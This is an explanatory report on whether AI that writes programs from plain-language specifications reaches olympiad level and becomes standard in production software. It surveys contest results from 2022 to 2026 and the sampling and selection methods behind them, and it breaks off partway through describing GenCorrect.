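# Will AI that writes programs from plain-language specifications reach Olympiad level and become standard in production software?

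## What the question asks and the terms it rests on

Program synthesis means automatically producing a working program from a description of what it should do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time the description had to be something precise, such as a logical formula or a set of examples. That changed around 2021, when language models trained on large amounts of code began to write short programs from a few sentences of ordinary English.

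The question covers two claims. The contest claim is that AI given a problem in ordinary language will program as well as the best human contestants. The production claim is that these systems will then routinely write the code that businesses run. The contest claim came true between 2025 and 2026. The production claim is partly true, and how true it is depends on what "standard" means.

Joining the two claims with "then" puts contest skill first and implies that it carries over, so that whatever lets a system solve an olympiad problem also lets it change a company's billing code without breaking it. Either assumption could be wrong. A system might win every contest and still be little use at work, because contests leave out most of the job. Or programmers might rely on mediocre tools years before any of those tools earns a medal. As an early sign of this, Poesia (2023), in the Stanford lecture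 *Code Generation*, judged code models already quite helpful to people who could guide them, at a time when the best contest system performed like a novice with a few months to a year of training.

### Programs from proofs, searches and examples

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, defines the task as finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed as a specification. The specification is a description the program must satisfy, and it can be a logical relation between inputs and outputs, a few sample inputs with their outputs, a step-by-step trace, a slow program that needs a faster equivalent, or a passage of natural language. Unlike a compiler, which translates code that already states what to do at each step, a synthesizer has to find the steps.

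In the oldest approach, researchers used an automated theorem prover to prove that an output with the desired properties exists for every input, then extracted a program from the proof. Such a program is correct by construction if the specification is right, but writing a complete formal specification was often as hard as writing the program. For example, a specification for sorting a list might require only that each element of the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2] would satisfy it. Poesia adds the conditions that the output must have the same length as the input and that each of its elements must occur in the input. A program that just repeats the smallest element would still satisfy all of these conditions, for instance by returning [1, 1, 1] for [3, 1, 2].

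Other researchers turned to search, in which a machine tries candidate programs until one fits. The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, so researchers had to find ways to narrow the search. In Sketch, the programmer writes a partial program with holes and the machine fills them in. FlashFill, which Microsoft shipped in Excel 2013, uses a small language of text manipulations and often needs only one or two examples of what the user wants done to a column. These tools worked within narrow limits. Gulwani and colleagues reported that one of the best systems then available for finding shorter versions of a given function could explore a space of 10^79 programs. Rediscovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard routine for computing a file's fingerprint, would mean exploring 10^5943. They concluded that program synthesis was still rarely applicable to industrial-size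 projects.

Language models take a different approach. They predict how a text continues, and a likely continuation of a function's description is its code. GPT-3, a general model from the company OpenAI, could already write very simple functions this way without being trained for it. In 2021 OpenAI trained Codex, a model with 12 billion parameters, mostly on code, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. The grader checks each submitted program with hidden tests, which the program's author has not seen. Codex solved a fair number of the problems, while GPT-3 solved none. Search remains in use, and MIT's course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis* describe language models as a way to guide the search for programs and support less formal specifications.

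This report uses three terms for what drives these models. Training compute is the computation used to make a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Test-time compute is the computation used when a finished model works on a problem, for instance by writing a hundred candidate programs instead of one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of writing at least one correct program in a hundred attempts. (Real attempts are less independent than that, and on some problems p is close to zero.) Someone still has to pick out the correct program. Reinforcement learning with executable rewards is training in which a model writes programs, a computer runs them, and the training strengthens whatever produced the ones that pass. Both this training and the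 selection of correct programs work best where a computer can check the answer, which is easier to arrange in a contest than in a business.

### Why ordinary language is an ambiguous specification

Even examples leave much of the intended program unspecified. If a user shows FlashFill that "John Smith" should become "Smith, J.", millions of programs in its small language may produce that output, but most of them would get other names wrong.

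Sentences are ambiguous too, yet people mostly understand one another, partly because a listener considers what else the speaker could have said. Poesia illustrates this with an example. Suppose the only objects in view are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker may say only "blue", "green", "circle" or "square". The speaker says "blue". Literally, the word fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well, but someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right object from it, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time, and one who means the blue square says it half the time. The listener should therefore put 60% on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle. Users of a synthesizer built on this reasoning needed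 fewer examples to get the program they wanted.

The calculation depends on a short list of possible meanings that both parties know, and a request for software rarely comes with one. A deeper obstacle is that no reader can infer from a request what its writer has not yet decided. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesis tool.

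### How the contests keep score

Programming contests remove most of this ambiguity by design, and they differ in how they reward a partly right answer.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest in which school students compete individually. Under the 2025 rules (IOI, 2025), contestants faced three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day. Each task was worth 100 points, so a perfect score was 600. A task is divided into subtasks, which are typically easier or smaller versions of the full problem. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of that subtask's test cases, so one failed case can lose all the subtask's points. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all their submissions. Someone whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, ends with 70. Contestants may submit up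 to 50 programs per task and lose no points for failures. After each submission, they see their subtask scores and, for any subtask not fully solved, the type of result on one of the worst test cases. They never see the test data.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is harsher than the IOI. Three university students share one computer for five hours, and the judges accept or reject each program outright. The ICPC ranks teams by problems solved and then by total time. Each solved problem adds to a team's total the minutes from the start of the contest to its acceptance, plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt. A system that submits many guesses would do much better under IOI rules than under ICPC rules.

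AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites twelve finalists to each of two divisions of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm division resembles the other contests. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900 to 2,500 points, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. The heuristic division sets a single problem whose best possible answer is very hard to find, and contestants compete to produce better answers than one another. They can resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking uses fresh inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs used during the contest helps little.

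"Olympiad level" can refer to two bars in these contests. Gold level means a score at or above the gold-medal threshold. Under IOI's *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024), that threshold is the highest score that gives gold to at least one twelfth of contestants, so it changes with each year's field. "Above the best human" means a score higher than that of every human contestant on the same problems. At the 2025 ICPC final, the four gold-medal teams solved 11, 10, 10 and 9 of the twelve problems, according to the results archive CPHOF (2025). A fifth team also solved nine but missed gold by 22 minutes of total time. To beat every team, an entrant needed to solve all twelve problems, or eleven in less than the winners' 1,478 minutes. At the IOI, the stricter bar can be impossible to meet, since no machine can beat a student who scores the maximum of 600. The heuristic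 format usually has no maximum score.

### Three readings of "standard"

Production software is software that real users or businesses depend on and that someone has a duty to maintain. That duty distinguishes it from a contest program, which needs no upkeep once the judges have accepted it. *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) includes maintaining a program, as its goals change and errors surface, among the steps that a machine programming system might automate.

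For AI to be standard in such software could mean any of the following:

- Adoption: most programmers use AI in their work.
- Share: AI writes most new code.
- Autonomy: AI turns written requests into merged code, meaning code that has become part of the product, without a person writing or checking each line.

Adoption, share and autonomy can differ widely within one company. If every programmer asks an AI an occasional question, adoption is complete, but AI may write only a tiny share of the code. If AI writes 90% of the code and engineers read all of it before release, the share is high but there is no autonomy. A survey can measure adoption. Measuring share requires records of the code itself and a rule for counting lines that a person later rewrites, and measuring autonomy requires knowing who reviewed which code. Autonomy is the most demanding of the three and the closest to the forecast's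 wording, since a system that works from a plain-language specification has only the request to go on.

### A contest task beside a business request

"Triple Peaks", a task from the 2025 IOI, asks for the number of triples of mountain peaks whose heights meet a stated condition. The IOI statement gives the name of the procedure to write, the type of its input and what it must return. The grader calls the procedure exactly once per test case. There are between 3 and 200,000 peaks, and each height is at least 1 and less than the number of peaks.

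Those limits are a large part of the specification. With 200,000 peaks there are about 1.3 quadrillion triples, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about fifteen days. A contestant therefore knows before writing any code that the obvious method, checking every triple, will fail on the largest inputs. The contestant also doesn't need to plan for missing or negative heights. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) likewise state that the test data in that contest will respect the stated format and bounds. If doubts remain, a committee rules on them, normally with "yes" or "no" and only where the statement is wrong, ambiguous or confusing. According to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), three questions about whether the graph in another 2025 task was connected were referred back to the statement, which already contained the answer.

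The manager of an online shop might ask a programmer to "let customers get a partial refund". Suppose a customer buys a coat for $80 and a scarf for $20, uses a voucher worth $10 off orders of $100 or more, and pays $90. She then returns the scarf. The refund could be $20, the scarf's listed price, or $18, if the discount is divided between the items in proportion to their prices. It could also be $10, because the coat alone would not have qualified for the voucher. A program that pays any of these amounts would satisfy the manager's request, but the customer would notice the difference.

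The voucher is one gap among many:

- Who may start a refund, and above what amount must a member of staff approve it?
- Does "partial" mean some of the items, or any sum the customer names? What about shipping and sales tax?
- How long after a purchase does the right last, and does it cover orders placed before the feature existed?
- What stops several partial refunds from adding up to more than the customer paid, particularly if two requests arrive in the same second?
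- Where does the money go if the card has expired, or if a gift card covered half the price?
- If the payment company's server fails to answer, should the program try again and risk paying twice?
- Which other records have to change: stock, invoices, loyalty points, the month's tax report?
- What happens to existing code that treats every order as either refunded or not?

Hidden tests for any of this exist only if someone writes them, and that person must first answer the questions. Poesia made the general point in 2023 that experiments with code models assumed short, self-contained problems with thorough tests already in place, whereas programmers spend much of their time discussing what to build and editing what exists. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that reads files, edits code, runs it and reacts to the results over many steps, can find some of the answers itself, such as how the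 shop records vouchers and what its payment code does after a failure. Other answers are in the shop's returns policy or with its accountant. Perhaps nobody at the shop has decided whether the scarf is worth $20, $18 or $10.

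## AI systems in programming contests, 2022 to 2026

AI systems reached gold level at the IOI in 2025, and by August 2026 they had outscored every human entrant at the ICPC, both AtCoder finals and the IOI. Some of these results are stronger evidence than others, mainly because some runs were live and others were replays.

In a live run, a system works on the problems during the contest, before anyone has published them. Its training data therefore cannot contain the solutions, and the developers get one attempt. In a replay, researchers give a system the problems of a past contest and compare its score with those of the original contestants. They can test many models on many contests this way, and run each model several times. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared models with the contestants of past olympiads. But the training data may contain the answers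 to an old contest, and developers who already know the problems can keep adjusting a system until it scores well.

### Replays and one live attempt, 2022 to 2024

The two earliest systems, DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) and AlphaCode 2 (2023), worked on past problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests and rates participants. DeepMind trained both specifically for contests. They generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, and a hand-built procedure picked ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and placed in the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei, Saraiva and colleagues, 2025).

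El-Kishky and colleagues work at OpenAI, and most of their paper concerns the company's own systems. One of these, o1-ioi, a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming problems, competed live in the 2024 IOI. It had ten hours to compete and could make 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as the contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

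Most of the difficulty was in choosing what to submit, because the system wrote gold-level programs but could not reliably identify them. It generated thousands of candidate programs, and a procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed for the IOI selected 50 per problem. Fifty chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average. When the team raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

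The system reached the 49th percentile at the IOI but the 98th in simulated Codeforces contests, largely because the competition at the IOI is stronger. Anyone can enter a Codeforces contest, whereas countries send only a few of their best students to the IOI. Percentiles from different contests are therefore of little use for measuring progress unless one knows who else took part.

OpenAI later replayed the 2024 problems with o3, a more capable reasoning model that used no contest-specific strategy. It scored 395.64, which is gold level, within the 50-submission limit. The team used a crude selection rule, generating 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. Leaked answers probably don't explain the score, because the contest took place after o3's training data cut-off and the team also searched that data for the problems. Because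 this was a replay, the live result for 2024 remains 213.

### Gold level in 2025

In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues, a team that included olympiad medallists, published LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest problems. The medallists examined how models failed on them. Without outside tools, the best models of the time still solved none of the problems in the hardest category.

Later models do much better on the collection as a whole. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, gave each model one attempt per problem. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.2%. Both are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These percentages cover the whole collection, so they don't show how many of the hardest problems the models still fail to solve. Live contests soon provided more direct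 evidence on hard problems.

In July 2025, OpenAI entered AtCoder's heuristic final with a model that heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* describes as specially adapted. After ten hours, it finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as about 1.81 trillion points against the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of about 9.5%. The model led for most of the contest and finished ahead of the other eleven human finalists. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

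OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI's online track for AI systems, which had the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission cap as the students' contest. Its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained no model for the event. It used several general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had just earned a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a light procedure for choosing among their programs. In 2024, the company needed a heavily specialised system to reach the middle of the field.

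OpenAI scored 533.29 at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), above the gold threshold of 438.3. The top student, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23, about 58 points higher, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a page that tracks benchmark results.

Other groups then reached gold level on the same problems in replays, some with much smaller models. GenCluster, a method for generating and selecting programs with an open-weight model, earned 446.75 points. Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia averaged 468 with a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They had removed the 2025 problems from its training data.

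At the ICPC final in Baku in September 2025, an AI system passed the stricter bar for the first time in these contests. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems within the five hours, while the best human team solved eleven. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same PDF as the students and that its programs went directly to an official ICPC judge. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company had trained no model specifically for the contest. Its general model GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last. The models could run code in a sandbox but had no internet access.

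Eleven of the answers were right on the first attempt, and the twelfth took nine attempts. The eight rejected programs would have added 160 minutes to a team's time, but a team that solves twelve problems ranks above one that solves eleven, regardless of time.

Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a total time of 677 minutes. This would have placed it second among the university teams. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system or the process that produced them.

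In December 2025, an AI agent won a lesser contest outright. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has AtCoder's permission to enter its agent in the site's regular heuristic contests as they happen. In May the agent placed 21st in a field of 1,000 people, according to the company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December it came first in a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The task was to plan production in a chain of machines, some of which make apples while others make more machines. The agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro several thousand times, at a total cost of about $1,300.

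Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he credited the win to an enormous number of trials and thought people were still better at one part of the reasoning. The agent won this contest, but its rating across all its contests only equalled that of the 66th-ranked active human.

### First place in 2026

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in July 2026 and won both divisions in exhibition matches at an event it sponsored. The organisers offered an extra 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and took first place, but no one in either division won the bonus.

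The organisers of the two-day heuristic final picked a problem that they hoped would favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. The size of the lead is hard to express because heuristic scores have no natural unit. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed several extra days of work to draw level, though he warned Understanding AI that nobody could be exact about it.

The result of the algorithm final, held the next day, is easier to interpret. OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the full 8,300 points. The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. No human finalist solved problems C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D to reach that score.

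The winning score does not show how much trouble the system had with two of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that it solved A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had tried D and E several times without success. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that these two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. He said that the system used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it spend more computation on each problem, and that it had no internet access. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the contest's problems six months earlier.

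The 2026 IOI followed in Tashkent in August, with an official count of 375 contestants from 92 delegations (The Times of Central Asia, *Uzbekistan Wins Four Medals as Tashkent Hosts Informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China took first place with 498.27 points (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026), while Nvidia's system scored 535.4.

Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. They kept to two five-hour sessions, 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. They had trained the underlying model, which has 550 billion parameters, for programming contests. The 2026 problems are a better test than those from the 2025 IOI, which the team used to choose its methods.

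The run was unofficial and is not in the official ranking. IOI staff did not supervise it, so the account of the conditions is Nvidia's own. A single run also involves luck. After the contest, the team repeated it five times with a simpler procedure, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 with a mean of 521.72. At least one of those runs would have lost narrowly to Xu, though the mean score was 23 points above his.

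Nvidia appears to be the only laboratory to have published a live result from that contest, although The Decoder had expected OpenAI to target it next. The ICPC has no 2026 result either. The organisers originally planned the final for 15–20 November 2026, as Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* reported, but the ICPC now lists it for 4–9 April 2027.

By November, publicly available models had passed Nvidia's score in replays. On Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of 18 problems from three years of the olympiad, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.89% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.06%. A perfect average requires all 600 points in each year, including 2026, when the best student earned 83%.

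The model works inside a general-purpose coding agent with no internet access and can run its own tests. Conditions are harder than the contest's in one respect: the model gets no score feedback, so it has to decide for itself when a program is finished. The usual worry about replays is that the problems were in the training data, but Vals AI notes that the 2026 problems came out after the developers had trained the models in question. Many models do worst on that year's problems, either because the problems are harder or because older ones have leaked into training data, but the two leading models show no such drop.

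Many current models do not reach gold level. The median score of the 47 models on the list is 52.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scores 51.83%, so the company's models went from about half the points to all of them within nine months.

The table lists the results in order. "Special" means that the developers trained or built the system for programming contests.

| Contest | System | Run and limits | Result | For comparison |
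|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, 2022 | AlphaCode (special) | Replay; 10 submissions per problem | About half as many problems solved as AlphaCode 2 | – |
| Codeforces, 2023 | AlphaCode 2 (special) | Replay; 10 submissions per problem | 85th percentile | – |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI o1-ioi (special) | Live; 10 hours, 50 submissions per problem | 213 of 600; 49th percentile | Gold: about 360 |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI o3 (general) | Replay; 50 submissions per problem | 395.64 | Gold: about 360 |
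| AtCoder regular heuristic contest, May 2025 | Sakana AI's agent (special) | Live | 21st | 1,000 human participants |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI (specially adapted) | Live exhibition; 10 hours | 2nd | Winner's score 9.5% higher |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI (general models) | Live, online track; 10 hours, 50 submissions per problem | 533.29; 6th | Best human: 591.23; gold: 438.3 |
| IOI 2025 | GenCluster (special method, open-weight model) | Replay | 446.75 | Gold: 438.3 |
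| IOI 2025 | Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model (special) | Replay; 50 submissions per problem | 468 on average | Gold: 438.3 |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI (general models) | Live, unranked; 5 hours, official judge | 12 of 12 problems | Best human team: 11 |
| ICPC 2025 | Google, advanced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Live, remote, unranked; 5 hours | 10 of 12 problems | Best human team: 11 |
| AtCoder regular heuristic contest, December 2025 | Sakana AI's agent (special, calling general models) | Live; 4 hours | 1st | 804 human participants |
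| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | Live exhibition; 2 days | 1st | 12 human finalists |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | OpenAI (model comparable to GPT-5.6) | Live exhibition; 7 hours | 8,300 of 8,300 points | Best human: 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model (special) | Live, unofficial and unsupervised; 10 hours, 50 submissions per problem | 535.4 | Best human: 498.27; gold: 361.12 |
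| IOI, three years including 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra (general) | Replay; one final program per problem, no score feedback | 100% | Best human in 2026: 83% |

### What the scores can be compared with

Contests are unusually good evidence of how well AI systems can program. Setters write new problems each year, so a system that solves one live has not looked up the answer. The same hidden tests grade every entry automatically, and some of the strongest programmers alive attempt the problems under the same time limit. At the 2025 ICPC and the 2026 AtCoder finals, AI systems solved problems that no human entrant did.

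IOI scores from different years are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 533.29 was enough for sixth place in 2025, while Nvidia's 535.4 would have won in 2026. Students found the 2026 problems harder, and the top score fell by 93 points and the gold threshold by 77. Nvidia's large model had averaged only 502 on the 2025 problems, 89 points below that year's winner. It would have won in 2026 partly because that year's problems were harder for students than for AI systems. This doesn't affect the perfect scores in the November replays, which no student could have beaten in any year.

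AI systems and people also struggle with different problems. In Baku, Gemini solved problem C within half an hour, while none of the 139 university teams solved it. The problem involved filling a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts as fast as possible. Yet Gemini failed on two problems that student teams did solve. At AtCoder, OpenAI's system quickly solved problem C, which no finalist solved, but spent about three hours on D, which the runner-up also solved. A higher total does not mean that the machine is better at every kind of problem, and users who judge difficulty by human standards will sometimes guess wrong about where it fails.

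The contestants have the same time limit but very unequal resources. An ICPC team has three people and one computer. Nvidia used up to 760 of its processors at once and generated as many as 1,000 candidate programs for a problem in the last round, and Ficek and colleagues say theirs is not an equal-resource comparison. A fixed time limit favors anyone who can pursue hundreds of ideas in parallel. Dębiak's estimate of a few more days supports this, since it implies that people could have matched the heuristic result with more time.

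This objection hardly affects whether AI can write such programs at all, but it does matter for how much time and money the AI needs. Even there, the objection is weaker than it was. In the Vals AI replays, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and about five dollars per problem, compared with the 100 minutes a student has at the IOI.

Contests also supply a grader, which is harder to find elsewhere. AI systems have made heavy use of the subtask scores that the IOI returns after each submission. On the 2025 IOI problems, Nvidia's large model used these scores to revise its programs, and its average rose from 343.9 points after ten submissions per problem to 502.0 after fifty. On ICPC problems, where the only feedback was a verdict on each submission, the same procedure raised the average from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6. Much of the gold-level performance of such systems thus came from repeated,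 detailed scoring of their incorrect programs without penalty.

The best models of late 2026 can solve IOI problems without that help, which the Vals AI set-up withholds. They still benefit from precise contest statements, which let a system build its own grader. El-Kishky and colleagues observed o3 writing a slow program that was easy to get right, then checking its fast program against the slow one on small inputs. A programmer adding partial refunds to an online shop can't write even the slow version until someone has decided how the voucher counts.

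## What made contest performance rise: experiments on training, sampling and selection

A contest score can rise because the model is better, because it gets more attempts at each problem, or because there is a better method for choosing which attempts to submit. Laboratories usually change all of these at once. A few papers vary one at a time, or report enough intermediate results to separate their effects. Their results are fairly consistent on sampling and selection but conflict on reinforcement learning.

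### AlphaCode's recipe

Most later contest systems adapt a method that DeepMind set out in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). DeepMind trained a model on public code from the website GitHub, then on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. On a new problem, the system went through four steps:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs. To make them differ, DeepMind asked for half in Python and half in C++, and attached randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem statement.
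2. The system ran each program on the one or two worked examples in the statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total.
3. Thousands of programs could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently. A second model therefore invented more test inputs. Nobody had the correct outputs for these, but programs that gave the same outputs on all of them probably did the same thing, so the system put them in one cluster.
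4. The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it had used ten submissions.

It started with the largest clusters because there are many ways to be wrong, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

With a thousand samples per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of DeepMind's validation problems. Ten thousand samples raised this to 26.2%, a hundred thousand to 31.8% and a million to 34.2%. When the team skipped the filter and picked ten programs at random, extra samples did not help. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, so a better model could match a weaker one's results with far fewer samples.

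For AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind improved how candidates are chosen by using a scoring model to pick the best one from each of the ten largest clusters (*AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*, 2023).

### What repeated attempts buy

A model that writes a correct program in only 2% of attempts (p = 0.02) has about a 98% chance of writing at least one in 200 independent attempts (k = 200), by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. But about 196 of those 200 programs are wrong, so the problem becomes choosing which to submit. Ten picked at random would include a correct one only 18% of the time, and fifty, the IOI's limit, would include one 64% of the time.

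The 98% applies to a single problem, but a contest mixes easy and hard ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows why the average over many problems rises much more slowly. Suppose a model succeeds 3.99% of the time on one problem and 0.01% of the time on another, still an average of 2%. After 200 attempts it has almost certainly solved the first but has only a 2% chance of having solved the second, so the expected share solved is 51%.

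When many problems have almost no chance of being solved in a single attempt, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks as a power law, roughly k^−α. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens if and only if the single-attempt success rates follow a power law near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how many more attempts it takes to halve the failures. For a single problem, the number of extra attempts is fixed, at 34 if each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Under the power law, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α). If α were 0.5, that would be a factor of four, so a developer would go from 200 attempts to 800 and then to 3,200. AlphaCode's slow gains from each tenfold increase in attempts fit this pattern.

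### Hand-written selection and a model that tests its own work

OpenAI extended AlphaCode's selection step for o1-ioi, the system it entered in the 2024 IOI. It split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input respects the subtask's limits. OpenAI kept an input if at least three quarters of the validators accepted it. It then ran the candidate programs on 256 of these inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs.

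The system then ranked the clusters by a learned estimate of quality, minus penalties for errors on the generated inputs, failures on the public examples and each program already submitted from that cluster. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system submitted programs for the hardest subtask first and rotated through the others. After solving an easier subtask, it discarded any program for a harder subtask whose outputs differed from the solution's on the easier inputs.

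*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports how much further training and program selection each added to a model's rating in simulated Codeforces contests. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673, and further reinforcement learning on programming problems raised this to 1807. The simplest selection rule, rejecting programs that failed the public examples, added 285 points, bringing the rating to 2092. The full procedure, which also used clustering and ranking, added another 122, for a rating of 2214.

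OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2724 without any of these strategies. Within a single attempt, it ran its own code on the examples, revised programs that failed and checked fast programs against slow ones, which was much of what the engineers had built around o1-ioi. The comparison implies that the hand-written strategies made up for a weakness in o1-ioi that more training largely removed.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from training. OpenAI gives no figure for how much more training o3 received, and does not report o3's score with o1-ioi's procedure added, which might have been higher. In the IOI replay, o3 also made many attempts and used a crude rule to choose among them, submitting those that had taken the most computation. A similar rule did worse than random choice with another model.

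### GenCluster's tournament

The other model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used it without further training in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, so differences between the scores they report for it come only from sampling and selection.

The GenCluster method begins much as o1-ioi did. The model writes 5,000 programs per subtask, along with test generators and validators, and the system clusters programs that behave identically on 100 test inputs. The system then runs a tournament in which each cluster is represented by its program with the longest reasoning and plays ten games against randomly drawn opponents. In each game, the model reads two programs and picks the better one. The system randomises their order because models acting as judges can favour whichever program comes later. It then ranks clusters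 by wins and submits from the top, starting with the hardest subtask and moving on once that subtask has full marks.

The team compared this with other rules, using 5,000 programs per subtask and 50 submissions per problem throughout. The rules differed by up to 169 points on the 2025 IOI:

| How the system chose programs | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
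| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs the most programs share | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest clusters did no better here than chance. Size is a useful signal when correct programs are common enough to form big clusters, but on IOI problems they are rare. Length of reasoning was a poor guide on its own, yet it added 40 points when it only had to pick the best program within a cluster. (The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much, since the GenCluster score at this scale comes from a single run.)

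More samples helped as long as the selection was good. GenCluster's score rose from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000. But the gap between its score and what unlimited submissions would have earned also widened, because there were more wrong programs to sort through. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was among the top 50 clusters, but all the subtasks of a problem share the same 50 submissions, so GenCluster could not try all 50 clusters for each one.

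The judge is a weak point because it may choose a program for its style, and the test inputs the model invents can miss the rare cases that separate a correct program from a nearly correct one. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) later reported that a verifier that works as an agent selected better programs than learned scoring models and earlier methods that run the code.

### GenCorrect's five rounds

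GenCluster uses its submissions mostly as attempts at a correct solution. GenCorrect, which Ficek and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses them to identify what is still missing. It splits the IOI's limit of 50 submissions into five rounds of ten.

In the first round, the model sees only the problem and writes up to 200 programs. The system removes those that don't compile or are obviously incomplete, then picks ten that differ as much as possible. It measures similarity by comparing short runs of adjacent symbols in the code, so it looks at how the programs are written and ignores how they behave. It starts with the program that looks most complete. From then on it adds the candidate c with the largest value of

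min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where C is the set of programs already picked and sim is the similarity of two programs. In words, it looks up how close each candidate is to its nearest neighbour among the programs already picked, and takes the candidate that is farthest away.

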